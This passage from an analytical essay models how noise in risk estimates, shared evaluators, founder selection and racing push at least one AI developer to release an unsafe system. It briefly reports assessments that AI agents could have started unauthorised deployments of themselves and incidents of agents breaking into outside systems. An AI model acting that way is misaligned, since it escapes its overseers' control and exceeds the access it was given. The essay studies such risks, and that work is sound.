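These differ from the simple threshold $B/(B+L)$ because the simple rule compares acting with getting nothing, while a state that pauses can still win safely. If a catastrophe is 8.9 times as bad as success is good, the simple rule allows a risk of up to 10%, but a state with a racing rival would accept 15%. If the ratio is 1.6, the simple rule allows up to 39%, but a state with a paused rival would already refuse 15%. When both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe win. Racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning to 82%, but its chance of a safe win only to about 70%. When the rival races, pausing lowers the chance of a safe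 win to 18% and still leaves the state exposed to a catastrophe caused by the rival.

So a developer's threshold may depend on what it expects the others to do. If it is sure another developer will release soon, it has less reason to hold back, and its threshold goes up. The model of separate errors leaves out this effect because its threshold is fixed. The figures from Roussel and colleagues depend heavily on their assumptions. If technological uncertainty is twice as large, the two values of $C$ fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

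### Ranges for the three inputs

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, $N$ | 3 | 5 at first, 11 after about half a year | 50 |
| Noise, σ, in log-odds | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Action threshold | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

The low value of $N$ allows for governments restraining some of their developers, and the high value allows for companies missing from the list of 33. A threshold of 0.1% suits somebody who thinks a catastrophe is 999 times as bad as success is good, and 10% suits somebody who thinks it is nine times as bad. We can check the range for $N$ against lists of names, but the range for σ rests on judgement, and the range for the threshold is little more than a choice of values.

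## Worked numbers for three to fifty developers

In the example used so far, the true risk is 10%, which is also the Forecasting Research Institute's median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid. The threshold is 2%, and the errors in the estimates are independent and normal, with σ = 1 in log-odds.

The true log-odds are −2.20, and the threshold is 1.69σ away. A lone developer's estimate crosses it 4.5% of the time, or about once in 22 releases.

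With ten developers, the largest error averages 1.54, so the most optimistic estimate has expected log-odds of −2.20 − 1.54 = −3.74. That is odds of about 1 to 42, or a risk of 2.3%, still slightly above the threshold. But the chance that all ten developers hold back is $0.955^{10}$, or 63%, so there is a 37% chance that at least one releases.

| $N$ | Who this could be | Lowest estimate | Chance of a release |
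|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The leading developers that remain after governments restrain some | 4.5% | 13% |
| 6 | The five largest American developers and the first follower to catch up | 3.0% | 24% |
| 10 | Most of the leading American and Chinese developers, after about half a year | 2.3% | 37% |
| 20 | The same developers and some smaller companies, after a year or more | 1.7% | 60% |
| 50 | Every company with a model of its own, including some missing from the list of 33 | 1.2% | 90% |

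The chance is 21% with five developers, 40% with eleven and 78% with 33. It reaches 50% at about fifteen.

It's easy to leave out the actor that matters, so the row for fifty is less far-fetched than it may look. Bostrom and colleagues recall that until the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of the magazine *The Progressive*, whom a count of $N = 4$ would have left out, then pieced the mechanism together and published it.

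### Why 2.3% is not the average lowest estimate

The third column shows an average of log-odds converted into a probability, which differs from an average of the probabilities themselves. For example, if two groups of ten developers have largest errors one standard deviation (0.59) below and above the usual 1.54, their lowest estimates are 4.1% and 1.3%. These average 2.7%, but the midpoint in log-odds is 2.3%. The average of the probabilities is higher because, for risks below 50%, a decrease in log-odds lowers the probability by less than an equal increase raises it.

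Numerical integration over all possible groups gives these averages:

| $N$ | Converted from expected log-odds | Average of the lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The difference shrinks as the group grows, because the largest error varies less and the probabilities are closer to zero. It's largest for a lone developer, whose estimate averages 13.4% when the true risk is 10%, even though the model's errors are unbiased in log-odds.

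Medians don't have this problem, since converting log-odds to probabilities keeps the estimates in the same order. The median lowest estimate for ten developers is 2.4% on either scale. The choice of average also doesn't affect the chance of a release, which depends only on whether any estimate is below 2%. In nine out of ten groups of ten, the lowest estimate is between 0.8% and 5.5%, so the 2% threshold is well inside that range.

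### Changing the noise

If σ is 0.5, the same threshold is 3.39σ away. If σ is 2, it is only 0.85σ away.

| $N$ | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035% | 4.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.11% | 13% | 48% |
| 6 | 0.21% | 24% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.35% | 37% | 89% |
| 20 | 0.70% | 60% | 99% |
| 50 | 1.7% | 90% | >99.9% |

Fifty developers with σ = 0.5 are far less likely to produce a release than three developers with σ = 2. With σ = 0.5, the chance of a release would reach 50% only with about 2,000 developers. The most optimistic of ten developers would typically put the risk at 4.9% if σ were 0.5 and at 0.5% if σ were 2.

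Most of this follows from the first row, where raising σ from 0.5 to 2 multiplies one developer's probability of crossing the threshold by more than 500, while going from three developers to fifty multiplies the number of chances to cross it by only about 17.

A release becomes more likely than not once the noise in the estimates, σ, exceeds 2.07 for three developers, 1.38 for six, 1.13 for ten, 0.93 for twenty and 0.77 for fifty. This threshold changes by a factor of only 2.7 between three developers and fifty, while the plausible range for σ, from 0.5 to 2, spans a factor of four. Uncertainty about σ can therefore matter more than uncertainty about $N$.

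Small mistakes about σ matter too. With ten developers, a σ of 0.9 gives a 26% chance of a release and a σ of 1.1 gives 47%. Keeping σ at 1 and changing the number of developers to seven or fourteen gives roughly the same two results. Since nobody knows σ to within 10%, a careful count of companies is of limited use.

### Changing the true risk and the threshold

For these two runs, σ is back at 1.

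| $N$ | Original example | True risk 5% | Threshold 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 43% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 24% | 68% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 37% | 85% | 7.9% |
| 20 | 60% | 98% | 15% |
| 50 | 90% | >99.9% | 34% |

A true risk of 5%, the Forecasting Research Institute's median for 2050 with rapid progress, is still two and a half times the 2% that the developers would accept. But the 2% threshold is only 0.95σ below the true risk, so a fairly ordinary error is enough to make a developer judge the risk acceptable.

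With ten developers, the overall chance of catastrophe (the chance of a release times the true risk) is higher when the true risk is 5% than when it is 10%, at 4.2% against 3.7%, because halving the risk more than doubles the chance that somebody releases. The 10% case still does more harm on balance if we also count the benefits of a release that goes well and treat a catastrophe as 49 times as bad as success is good. With σ = 2, somebody will very probably release in either case, so the chance of catastrophe is higher for the more dangerous system, at 8.9% against 4.9%.

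Lowering the threshold to 1% moves it to 2.40σ and cuts the chance of a release by almost four fifths with ten developers. The same change is much less effective if the estimates are noisier. With σ = 2, the chance falls only from 89% to 71%.

These calculations assume that developers wouldn't knowingly accept the true risk, but there is some reason to doubt that. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper that weighs extinction risk against economic growth, notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned risks of about 10–25% while their companies keep developing AI. A developer willing to accept a 10% risk could go ahead with the release in the example without an optimistic error, because an accurate estimate would be exactly at its limit.

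I wouldn't infer a threshold directly from those remarks, because the three were talking about AI as a whole, including whatever their competitors do, and a single release may add only a small part of that risk. But if their thresholds for a single release are that high, noise isn't the main problem, and better estimates would do little to prevent the release.

### Using the spread in the surveys

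We can take σ directly from people's stated estimates. For AI researchers, it was 1.63 in the 2024 survey and about 2.4 in the 2023 survey. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* gives the 95th percentile of the 2023 answers as 70%, which implies nearly the same σ for that year, 2.3.

People who work on AI safety disagree less. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with quartiles of 14% and 50%, which gives a σ of 1.35.

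The widest spread comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament of specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. According to a comment under the summit survey, the participants' estimates of AI extinction risk ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, even after excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. That implies a σ of about 4.1.

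If we keep the true risk at 10% and the threshold at 2%, and borrow only the spread from each group, the chance of a release is as follows:

| Source of σ | σ | 3 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.35% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 1.35 | 28% | 67% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | 1.63 | 38% | 80% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2.3 | 54% | 93% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | 4.1 | 71% | 98% |

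If we read all of the spread as independent error, we assume that each developer is a random draw from the survey's respondents and that every difference between respondents is a mistake about the same number. With the 2023 σ of 2.3, a release with a 50% chance of catastrophe would then be 1.69σ from the threshold, the same distance as the 10% release with σ = 1. Among ten developers, there would be a 37% chance that at least one put the risk below 2% and released the system. I find this hard to believe of companies that have tested the system.

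The tournament's results also don't look like independent noise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports the tournament's medians as 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, a difference of 2.1 log-odds units. If the errors were independent, knowing someone's group wouldn't help us predict their estimate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) points to a cause of such differences among AI experts themselves, since many of those it surveyed were skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety.

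Some estimates are too extreme to fit any bell curve of reasonable width. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from eleven well-known people, ranging from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy down to less than 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If the true risk is 10%, LeCun's figure is at least 7 log-odds units too low. With σ = 1, fewer than one estimate in 700 billion would be that optimistic. *The Economics of p(doom)* matches LeCun's figure to a scenario called "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI", which suggests an explanation other than noise. His figure is partly a prediction about developers' behavior, but a developer deciding on a release needs an estimate of how its own system will behave.

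The safety leaders' answers allow a rare check on the lowest estimate itself. With a median of 25% and a σ of 1.35, the lowest of 59 answers should be around 1.4%. It was actually 5%, and a bell curve would produce a minimum that high in only about one in 200 surveys. Selection is the likely reason, as with the audience at Harvard. Developers are selected too, but possibly in the opposite direction, because people who think AI is very dangerous may not want to build it.

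Still, much of the spread must be error. Grace and colleagues observe that when respondents give very different answers, not many of them can be close to the truth. Vague questions don't fully explain the spread. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. This question has a deadline and a fairly clear outcome, yet a quarter of the experts answered above 81% and another quarter below 30%. That corresponds to a σ of 1.7, slightly more than the 1.63 for the vaguer question about extinction.

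After the earlier rough correction for respondents having different deadlines in mind, σ is about 1.1 for the 2024 survey and 2.1 for the 2023 survey. If all of the remaining spread is independent error, the chance that at least one of ten developers releases is about 47% using the 2024 figure and 90% using the 2023 figure.

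## When developers share errors or differ from one another

Ten developers that all trust the same flawed safety test are less likely to include one extreme optimist than ten that have each made a separate mistake, but if the test is misleading enough, all ten may release. The model of separate errors leaves this out. In that model, every developer also has equally noisy estimates, the same true risk and the same threshold for release, but real developers probably differ in all three.

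### A shared part and a private part

Suppose each developer's error is the sum of a shared part, identical for everybody, and a private part. The correlation $\rho$ is the share of the error variance that all developers have in common. In units of $\sigma$, developer $i$'s error is

$$z_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,c+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,u_i,$$

where $c$ and all the $u_i$ are independent standard normal errors. The two variances, $\rho$ and $1-\rho$, add up to 1, so each developer on its own is exactly as noisy as before. The shared part moves all the estimates together and has no influence on which developer is the most optimistic. The largest error is therefore $\sqrt\rho\,c$ plus $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times the largest of the $u_i$. On average $c$ is zero and the largest $u_i$ is $e(N)$, which gives an expected largest error of

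$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;e(N).$$

For ten developers with $\rho=0.5$, this is $0.707\times1.539=1.09\sigma$, about what four or five independent developers would produce. Hartigan uses the same split for large groups of interchangeable normal errors. Their maximum behaves like one common normal term plus the maximum of independent normal terms.

Once we fix $c$, the private errors are independent and the old formula applies, with the threshold moved by the shared error. Averaging over all values of $c$ gives the crossing probability:

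$$P=1-\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}F\!\left(\frac{t-\sqrt\rho\,c}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)^{N}f(c)\,dc.$$

For ten developers, numerical integration gives:

| $\rho$ | Expected largest error | At least one crosses, $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ | All ten cross, $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54σ | 82% | 21% | 1.3% | 0.000001% |
| 0.5 | 1.09σ | 54% | 13% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.49σ | 30% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
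| 1 | 0 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 16% |

At $t=1$, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.5 cuts the chance of a release from 82% to 54%. The chance that all ten developers misjudge the step rises from one in 100 million to one in 200.

Correlation between developers' errors doesn't change the expected number of developers that cross, which is 1.59 at $t=1$, but it makes crossings happen together more often. When at least one developer crosses, the average number that do is 1.9 if the errors are independent and 2.9 if their correlation is $\rho=0.5$. Persuading only the most optimistic developer to wait is therefore less likely to be enough when errors are correlated.

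The protection that correlated errors provide nearly disappears for very dangerous steps. At $t=3$, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the crossing probability only from 1.3% to 1.1%. Two developers rarely make such a large error together unless their errors are almost identical, so correlation does little to reduce the chance that at least one developer crosses.

Shared errors also make averaging less useful. The average of ten independent estimates has an error of 0.32σ. With $\rho=0.5$, the error is 0.74σ, and adding more developers cannot bring it below 0.71σ.

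### Which σ the correction applies to

This correction is easy to misapply to survey data. In the formula, $\sigma$ is the distance of estimates from the truth, which includes the error they share. The observed spread $s$ in a survey excludes that shared error, so $s=\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$ and the expected largest error is $s\,e(N)$. Multiplying $s$ by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ would remove the shared error twice.

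Shared errors lower the chance of a release when they replace private errors, but they can raise it when they are added to private errors. In the example with a true risk of 10% and a 2% threshold, ten developers with independent errors and $\sigma=1$ have a 37% chance of producing a release. If $\sigma=1$ describes only the visible spread between developers, and all ten also share an error with a standard deviation of 1, the chance rises to 44%. The expected largest error is still 1.54, but the shared error sometimes lowers all ten estimates towards the threshold.

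The central value of 1 for $\sigma$ came mostly from surveys, so this second reading is probably closer to the truth for AI developers.

### When some pairs share more than others

Assuming that every pair of developers has equally correlated errors is a simplification. Errors may be much more strongly correlated between two developers in the same city than between either of them and a developer in another country. In 1962 David Slepian proved an inequality that covers such cases. It compares two groups of developers whose errors are normally distributed with the same averages and standard deviations. If every pair in the first group is at least as strongly correlated as the matching pair in the second, the first group is at least as likely to have all its errors below any given threshold.

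The first group is therefore no more likely than the second to contain a developer that crosses, and its expected largest error is no higher. This makes the figures for independent errors upper bounds as long as no two developers' errors are negatively correlated. A developer that habitually disagreed with its rivals could break this condition. The inequality can also fail if the errors aren't normally distributed.

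If ten developers form two blocs of five, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each bloc and none between blocs, the expected largest error is about 1.30σ by direct calculation. This lies within the bounds given by Slepian's inequality, which are 1.09σ if every pair of developers had a correlation of 0.5 and 1.54σ if all ten errors were independent. Having two separate research cultures therefore removes much of the protection that shared errors provide.

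Hartigan proved that, for large groups, the expected maximum is at least about $\lambda\sqrt{2\ln N}$, in units of $\sigma$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. When all pairs have the same correlation, $\lambda$ is $1-\rho$. The maximum actually grows as $\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\sqrt{2\ln N}$ in that case, so at $\rho=0.5$ the bound is about 30% too low. If any two developers have identical errors, $\lambda$ is zero and the bound is useless, even though one duplicate in a group of ten changes the expected maximum very little.

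### Where shared errors come from

Nobody has measured $\rho$ for AI developers, and doing so would be hard because it requires known outcomes to compare the estimates with. But there is evidence that the developers draw on the same people, tests and assessors.

Staff carry methods and assumptions from one company to another. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was vice president of research at OpenAI and worked at Google Brain before that, according to the introduction in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). His career connects three of the main developers, though one career is little evidence about $\rho$. Geoffrey Irving, whose estimate of extinction risk was about 50%, has also worked at two of those developers.

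Common tests are a more direct source of shared errors. In February 2025 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations, agreed to develop new tests with the US AI Safety Institute. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes an arrangement in which model builders of any size can test a model once and share the results with a network of government institutes. This saves work, but if the tests miss a danger, the results of every builder that uses them will miss it too.

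Some weaknesses affect the whole field. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, expects evaluations to become less accurate as they move from single models to systems of many agents. Developers that all use this immature science may overlook the same things, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

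A single evaluator can also assess several companies together. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, did so in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reached the single overall judgement that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments of themselves, but not made them very hard to stop. If METR misjudged the danger, all four developers received the same mistaken assessment.

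METR is unusually open about pressures that would bias such a judgement in one direction. Companies could leave the pilot silently, and METR depends on good working relationships with them. It sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but any error from these pressures would be common to all four companies and probably optimistic, whereas the model's shared error $c$ is equally likely to be optimistic or pessimistic.

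### What an outside evaluator changes

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By mid-October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

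If access to a company's confidential evidence works as intended, the evaluator will have a better estimate, which the company can use to improve its own. The two will also be reading the same evidence. Three weeks after Anthropic announced the access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) noted that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain. Access removes errors caused by missing information, but it can't settle how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

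We can put rough numbers on the trade. Suppose ten developers have independent errors with $\sigma=1$, and one evaluator, just as noisy as they are, gives all of them its estimate. Each developer averages the evaluator's log-odds with its own. Half of every error is now the developer's and half is the evaluator's, so that

$$\sigma=\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}=0.71,\qquad \rho=\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+0.5^2}=0.5.$$

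The noise has fallen and the correlation has risen. The expected largest error halves, from 1.54 to 0.77. In the example with a true risk of 10% and a 2% threshold:

| What the ten developers use | Chance of a release |
|---|---|
| Only their own estimates | 37% |
| Average of their own and a separate evaluator's | 8.0% |
| Average of their own and one shared evaluator's | 5.7% |
| Only the shared evaluator's estimate | 4.5% |

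The last row may be surprising, because no developer's estimate has become more accurate. The ten developers now share a single chance of a large optimistic error instead of having ten independent chances. But in that row, if one developer releases, all ten do, so no cautious developer is left whose doubts might alert the others.

One shared evaluator is better than ten separate ones only because each developer decides alone. If the developers decided together based on their average estimate, separate evaluators would be much better, because the average would have an error of 0.22, compared with 0.52 for a shared evaluator.

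All of this assumes an unbiased evaluator. Reuters reports that experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and a developer may prefer one it expects to be lenient. Suppose the shared evaluator's estimates are on average one log-odds unit too low, so that it tends to estimate a 10% risk as 3.9%. The chance of a release in the third row then rises from 5.7% to 23%. This is still below 37%, so even a fairly lenient evaluator would help in this example, as long as the developers were not already relying on it.

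It is less clear how much correlation the pledges have created. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic's evaluators are METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, so METR is the only evaluator the two companies share. METR had also examined the incidents at both companies in which AI agents broke into outside systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

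METR's work also differs between the two companies. The November report on Anthropic covers how much AI speeds up the company's research, while at OpenAI METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. The two companies will therefore share METR's methods and assumptions more than its findings. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the OpenAI agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge because they are brief pilots that give evaluators no access to internal chat and limit whom they may talk to. Such narrow access would reduce the noise in risk estimates less than broader access would.

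Redactions make the exchange less useful to everyone else. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Another developer can adopt METR's conclusion but can't check how METR reached it, so it also adopts any error in the conclusion without a chance to notice it.

### One developer with much noisier estimates

If the errors are independent but the developers are not equally careful, the formula for the crossing probability needs only a small change. The chance that all errors stay below a line is the product of the individual chances, as Padua, Borres and Gumanoy (2013), in *On the Distribution of the Maximum of n Independent Normal Random Variables*, write it for the peak load of an electricity network, where demand varies more in some hours than in others. With a threshold $t$ units from the truth and a standard deviation of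 $\sigma_i$ for developer $i$,

$$P=1-F(t/\sigma_1)\,F(t/\sigma_2)\cdots F(t/\sigma_N).$$

Take nine developers with $\sigma=1$ and a tenth with $\sigma=3$. At $t=2$, each of the nine crosses 2.3% of the time. The tenth needs an error of only two thirds of its own standard deviation, and it crosses 25% of the time. The chance that at least one crosses is

$$1-0.977^9\times0.748=39\%,$$

compared with 21% for ten equal developers. The nine careful developers together have a 19% chance of producing a release, which is less than the noisy one has alone. Removing the noisy developer would bring the total down from 39% to 19%, and removing one of the others would bring it down to 38%.

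The noisy developer matters most when the step is most dangerous:

| Distance to threshold | Ten equal developers | Nine equal and one with $\sigma=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $t=1$ | 82% | 87% |
| $t=2$ | 21% | 39% |
| $t=3$ | 1.3% | 17% |

At $t=3$, almost all the risk of a release comes from one company. The expected largest error in this group is 2.10, and a group of equally careful developers would need about 35 members to reach that figure. An average $\sigma$ for the industry can therefore be badly misleading, and so can a count that weights every company equally.

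Developers differ in how much they test, or at least in how much testing they publish. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the documentation mentioned no safety testing before release, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results, and Transformer thought v3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. But a developer that doesn't test has little to go on except its starting beliefs, so its estimate of the risk could be far too high or far too low, and only an estimate that is too low leads to a harmful release.

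How a company makes decisions could have a similar effect. Averaging four independent views halves the noise, so a company where one person decides can have a risk estimate twice as noisy as a company where four people do, even if both have the same test results.

### When some systems really are safer

So far every developer has faced the same true risk. Suppose instead that each developer is about to release its own system, and that some systems are safer than others. We assume that the systems' differences from average safety, measured in log-odds, are normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$. A favourable estimate can now result from an optimistic error or from a safer system.

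What we see is the sum of the two, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$. The most favourable of $N$ estimates is therefore on average $e(N)\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$ better than the average true risk would justify. For normal variables, each component is responsible on average for a share of the sum equal to its share of the variance. The error's share is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$, which leaves

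$$\text{expected error of the most favourable estimate}=e(N)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}.$$

With $\tau=0$ this is the familiar $\sigma\,e(N)$. With ten developers, $\sigma=1$ and an average true risk of 10%, the results are as follows (averages in log-odds, converted to percentages):

| $\tau$ | Most favourable estimate | True risk of that system | Optimistic error |
|---|---|---|---|
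| 0 | 2.3% | 10% | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 7.3% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.35% | 0.70% | 0.69 |

If the real differences are as large as the noise, half of the leading developer's optimism is justified. Its system has a risk of 3.6%, which is much lower than the average system's 10% but still well above the 2% that the developer thinks it has met. In this example, the system with the most favourable estimate has a typical true risk below 2% only if $\tau$ exceeds about 1.4.

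Real differences in risk reduce the leader's error but don't necessarily make mistaken releases rarer. With $\tau=1$, the estimates are more spread out, and 11.5% of them fall below 2%, compared with 4.5% when $\tau=0$. Only about a quarter of these low estimates belong to systems whose true risk is below 2%. The chance that at least one of ten developers releases a system that it shouldn't is 59%, up from 37%. These releases do less harm on average, because a system whose estimate falls below 2% has a typical true risk of 3.3%.

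There is some reason to think that $\tau$ isn't zero. Transformer points out that companies that keep their weights private can refuse dangerous requests and ban users, while anyone can strip such protections from an open-weight model. Two equally capable systems would then carry different risks of misuse. But public reports don't help much in separating real differences from errors. In its joint assessment of four companies, METR tried not to invite safety comparisons between them. When a developer rates its own system as unusually safe, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference is real.

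### Who starts an AI company

Existing developers are not a random sample of everyone who could have founded one, because people who thought the project too dangerous mostly stayed out. Suppose a hundred people or groups could have started a frontier AI company, their errors were independent with the same $\sigma$, and the ten most optimistic did so. The most optimistic of these ten is also the most optimistic of the hundred, so its expected error is $2.51\sigma$, rather than the $1.54\sigma$ expected if the ten had been chosen at random.

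The ten most optimistic of a hundred developers are too optimistic by 1.73σ on average, and even the tenth is too optimistic by about 1.3σ. In the standard example, with a 10% true risk, a 2% threshold and $\sigma=1$, there is a 99% chance that at least one of these ten decides to release, against 37% for ten developers chosen at random. On average, four or five of the most optimistic ten would be willing to release. Their estimates would also be fairly close together, which an outsider might mistake for a sign of accuracy.

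This is an extreme case because it assumes that the founders still hold the beliefs they started with. A developer learns a good deal between its founding and a release. If the correlation between its error at founding and its error at release is 0.5, the average error of the ten developers falls to about 0.9σ. The expected largest error falls much less, to about 2.2σ, because the new errors spread the group out again.

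Selection could also work on a different belief, founders' confidence that they can handle safety better than others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the paper on the incentive to move first, collects the reasons that three founders have given. Amodei wanted Anthropic at the frontier so that it could influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk founded xAI to counter what he saw as the misalignment of OpenAI and Google, and Altman has argued that American-led AI is the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. The paper interprets all three reasons as signs of this confidence. That interpretation is a stretch for Altman's argument, which is more about who controls the technology than about whether it works safely.

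Founders of this kind may be quite pessimistic about AI in general, but they have selected themselves for thinking that their own system will be safer than other people's, and a release depends on that estimate. They can't all be the safest, but some may be right that they are safer than most, in which case part of the selected optimism is justified, as in the calculation with $\tau$.

### When a rival's release changes the threshold

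A developer may also accept more risk because it expects somebody else to act. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* works this out for two players in a race that only one can win. Let $r$ be the risk of catastrophe, $V$ the value of the prize, $I$ the cost of deploying and $D$ the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. In the winner-takes-all case, the two payoffs are

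$$\text{deploy first: }(1-r)V-rD-I,\qquad\text{let the rival deploy: }-rD.$$

The term $rD$ appears in both and cancels, so a player will deploy whenever $(1-r)V>I$, however large $D$ is. In the paper, this lowers the prize value needed to trigger deployment. Expressed as an action threshold, it raises the risk that a developer will accept. With $V=1$, $D=49$ and $I=0.1$, a developer without rivals would deploy if the risk were below 1.8%. With a rival about to deploy, it would accept anything up to 90%. If the true risk is 10%, it will deploy even with a perfectly accurate estimate, so the outcome no longer depends on noise.

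The argument depends on the developer wanting to be the winner. Bostrom and colleagues describe a developer that wants only what is good for everyone, so it gets the same value from a release whoever makes it. Call that value $v$, and let $q$ be the chance that the rival releases if the developer waits. Releasing is worth $v$ and waiting is worth $qv$, so releasing is better exactly when $v$ is positive. The expected behaviour of rivals therefore doesn't change this developer's threshold.

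That changes if the developer thinks its own system is safer. Suppose it puts its own risk at 10% and the rival's at 12%, with a benefit of 1 and a loss of 49. Its own release is then worth −4 and the rival's is worth −5. A purely well-meaning developer will release a system that it expects to do net harm if it is more than 80% sure that the rival would otherwise go ahead. The effect is stronger for a self-interested player. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adds $D$ times the difference in safety to that player's gain from moving first. With $D=49$, a believed advantage of two percentage points is worth 0.98, about as much as the entire prize.

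The two-player model has the rival ready to deploy for certain. Between certainty and no rival at all, and ignoring the cost $I$, a self-interested developer's threshold is

$$r<\frac{V}{V+(1-q)D}.$$

With $V=1$ and $D=49$, the threshold is 2% for $q=0$, 3.9% for $q=0.5$ and 17% for $q=0.9$. In a group, $q$ is the chance that at least one other developer is willing to release, so each developer's threshold depends on the others' thresholds. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that everyone knows $q$, the true risk is 10% and $\sigma=1$. With five developers, the thresholds rise from 2% and settle at about 3.1%, and the chance of a release rises from 21% to 43%. With ten, the thresholds never settle. They rise from 2% to 3.0%, 5.0% and then 17%, by which point practically every developer is willing to release. The number of developers matters much more here than it does with fixed thresholds.

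A version of this reasoning appears in public debate. Transformer raises the concern that DeepSeek's apparent lack of testing strengthens the case for American companies to cut corners too, since a dangerous model would exist anyway.

How far the cancellation applies to real developers depends on timing. Both payoffs contain the same $r$, even though risk in the model falls as safety research continues. If the rival won't be ready for another six months, waiting allows six more months of research. If that research lowered the risk from 10% to 5%, waiting would save $0.05\times49=2.45$, which is more than the whole prize, and $D$ would affect the decision again. The model fits two developers that are ready in the same week better than it fits a leader whose followers are four to seven months behind. The model also gives the winner the whole prize, and if the loser received half of it, there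 would be no reason to move first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that if monitoring reliably shows that a rival is far from ready, a leader can return to its ordinary threshold. Near the end of a race, monitoring can have the opposite effect, because a developer that sees its rival about to deploy may release an unfinished system first.

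## What a developer should do if it may be the most optimistic

A developer usually can't tell whether its own estimate is the most optimistic, but it can allow for that possibility by acting only if the estimate is more than barely favourable.

### A stricter margin for each developer

The simplest rule starts from the chance of a wrong step that the whole group can tolerate. Suppose $N$ independent developers want to keep that chance at 5%, and each accepts the same individual chance $a$. Then $1-(1-a)^N=0.05$, so

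$$a=1-0.95^{1/N}.$$

For ten developers, $a$ is 0.51%, so each needs a margin of 2.57σ, compared with 1.64σ for a lone developer that accepts a 5% chance of a mistake. Statisticians make the same correction when they run several tests at once.

The last column of the table applies the rule to the usual example, a release with a true risk of 10% and $\sigma=1$.

| $N$ | Chance each may accept | Required margin | Release only if the estimate is below |
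|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.64σ | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 2.12σ | 1.3% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.32σ | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 2.57σ | 0.85% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 2.80σ | 0.67% |
| 50 | 0.10% | 3.08σ | 0.51% |

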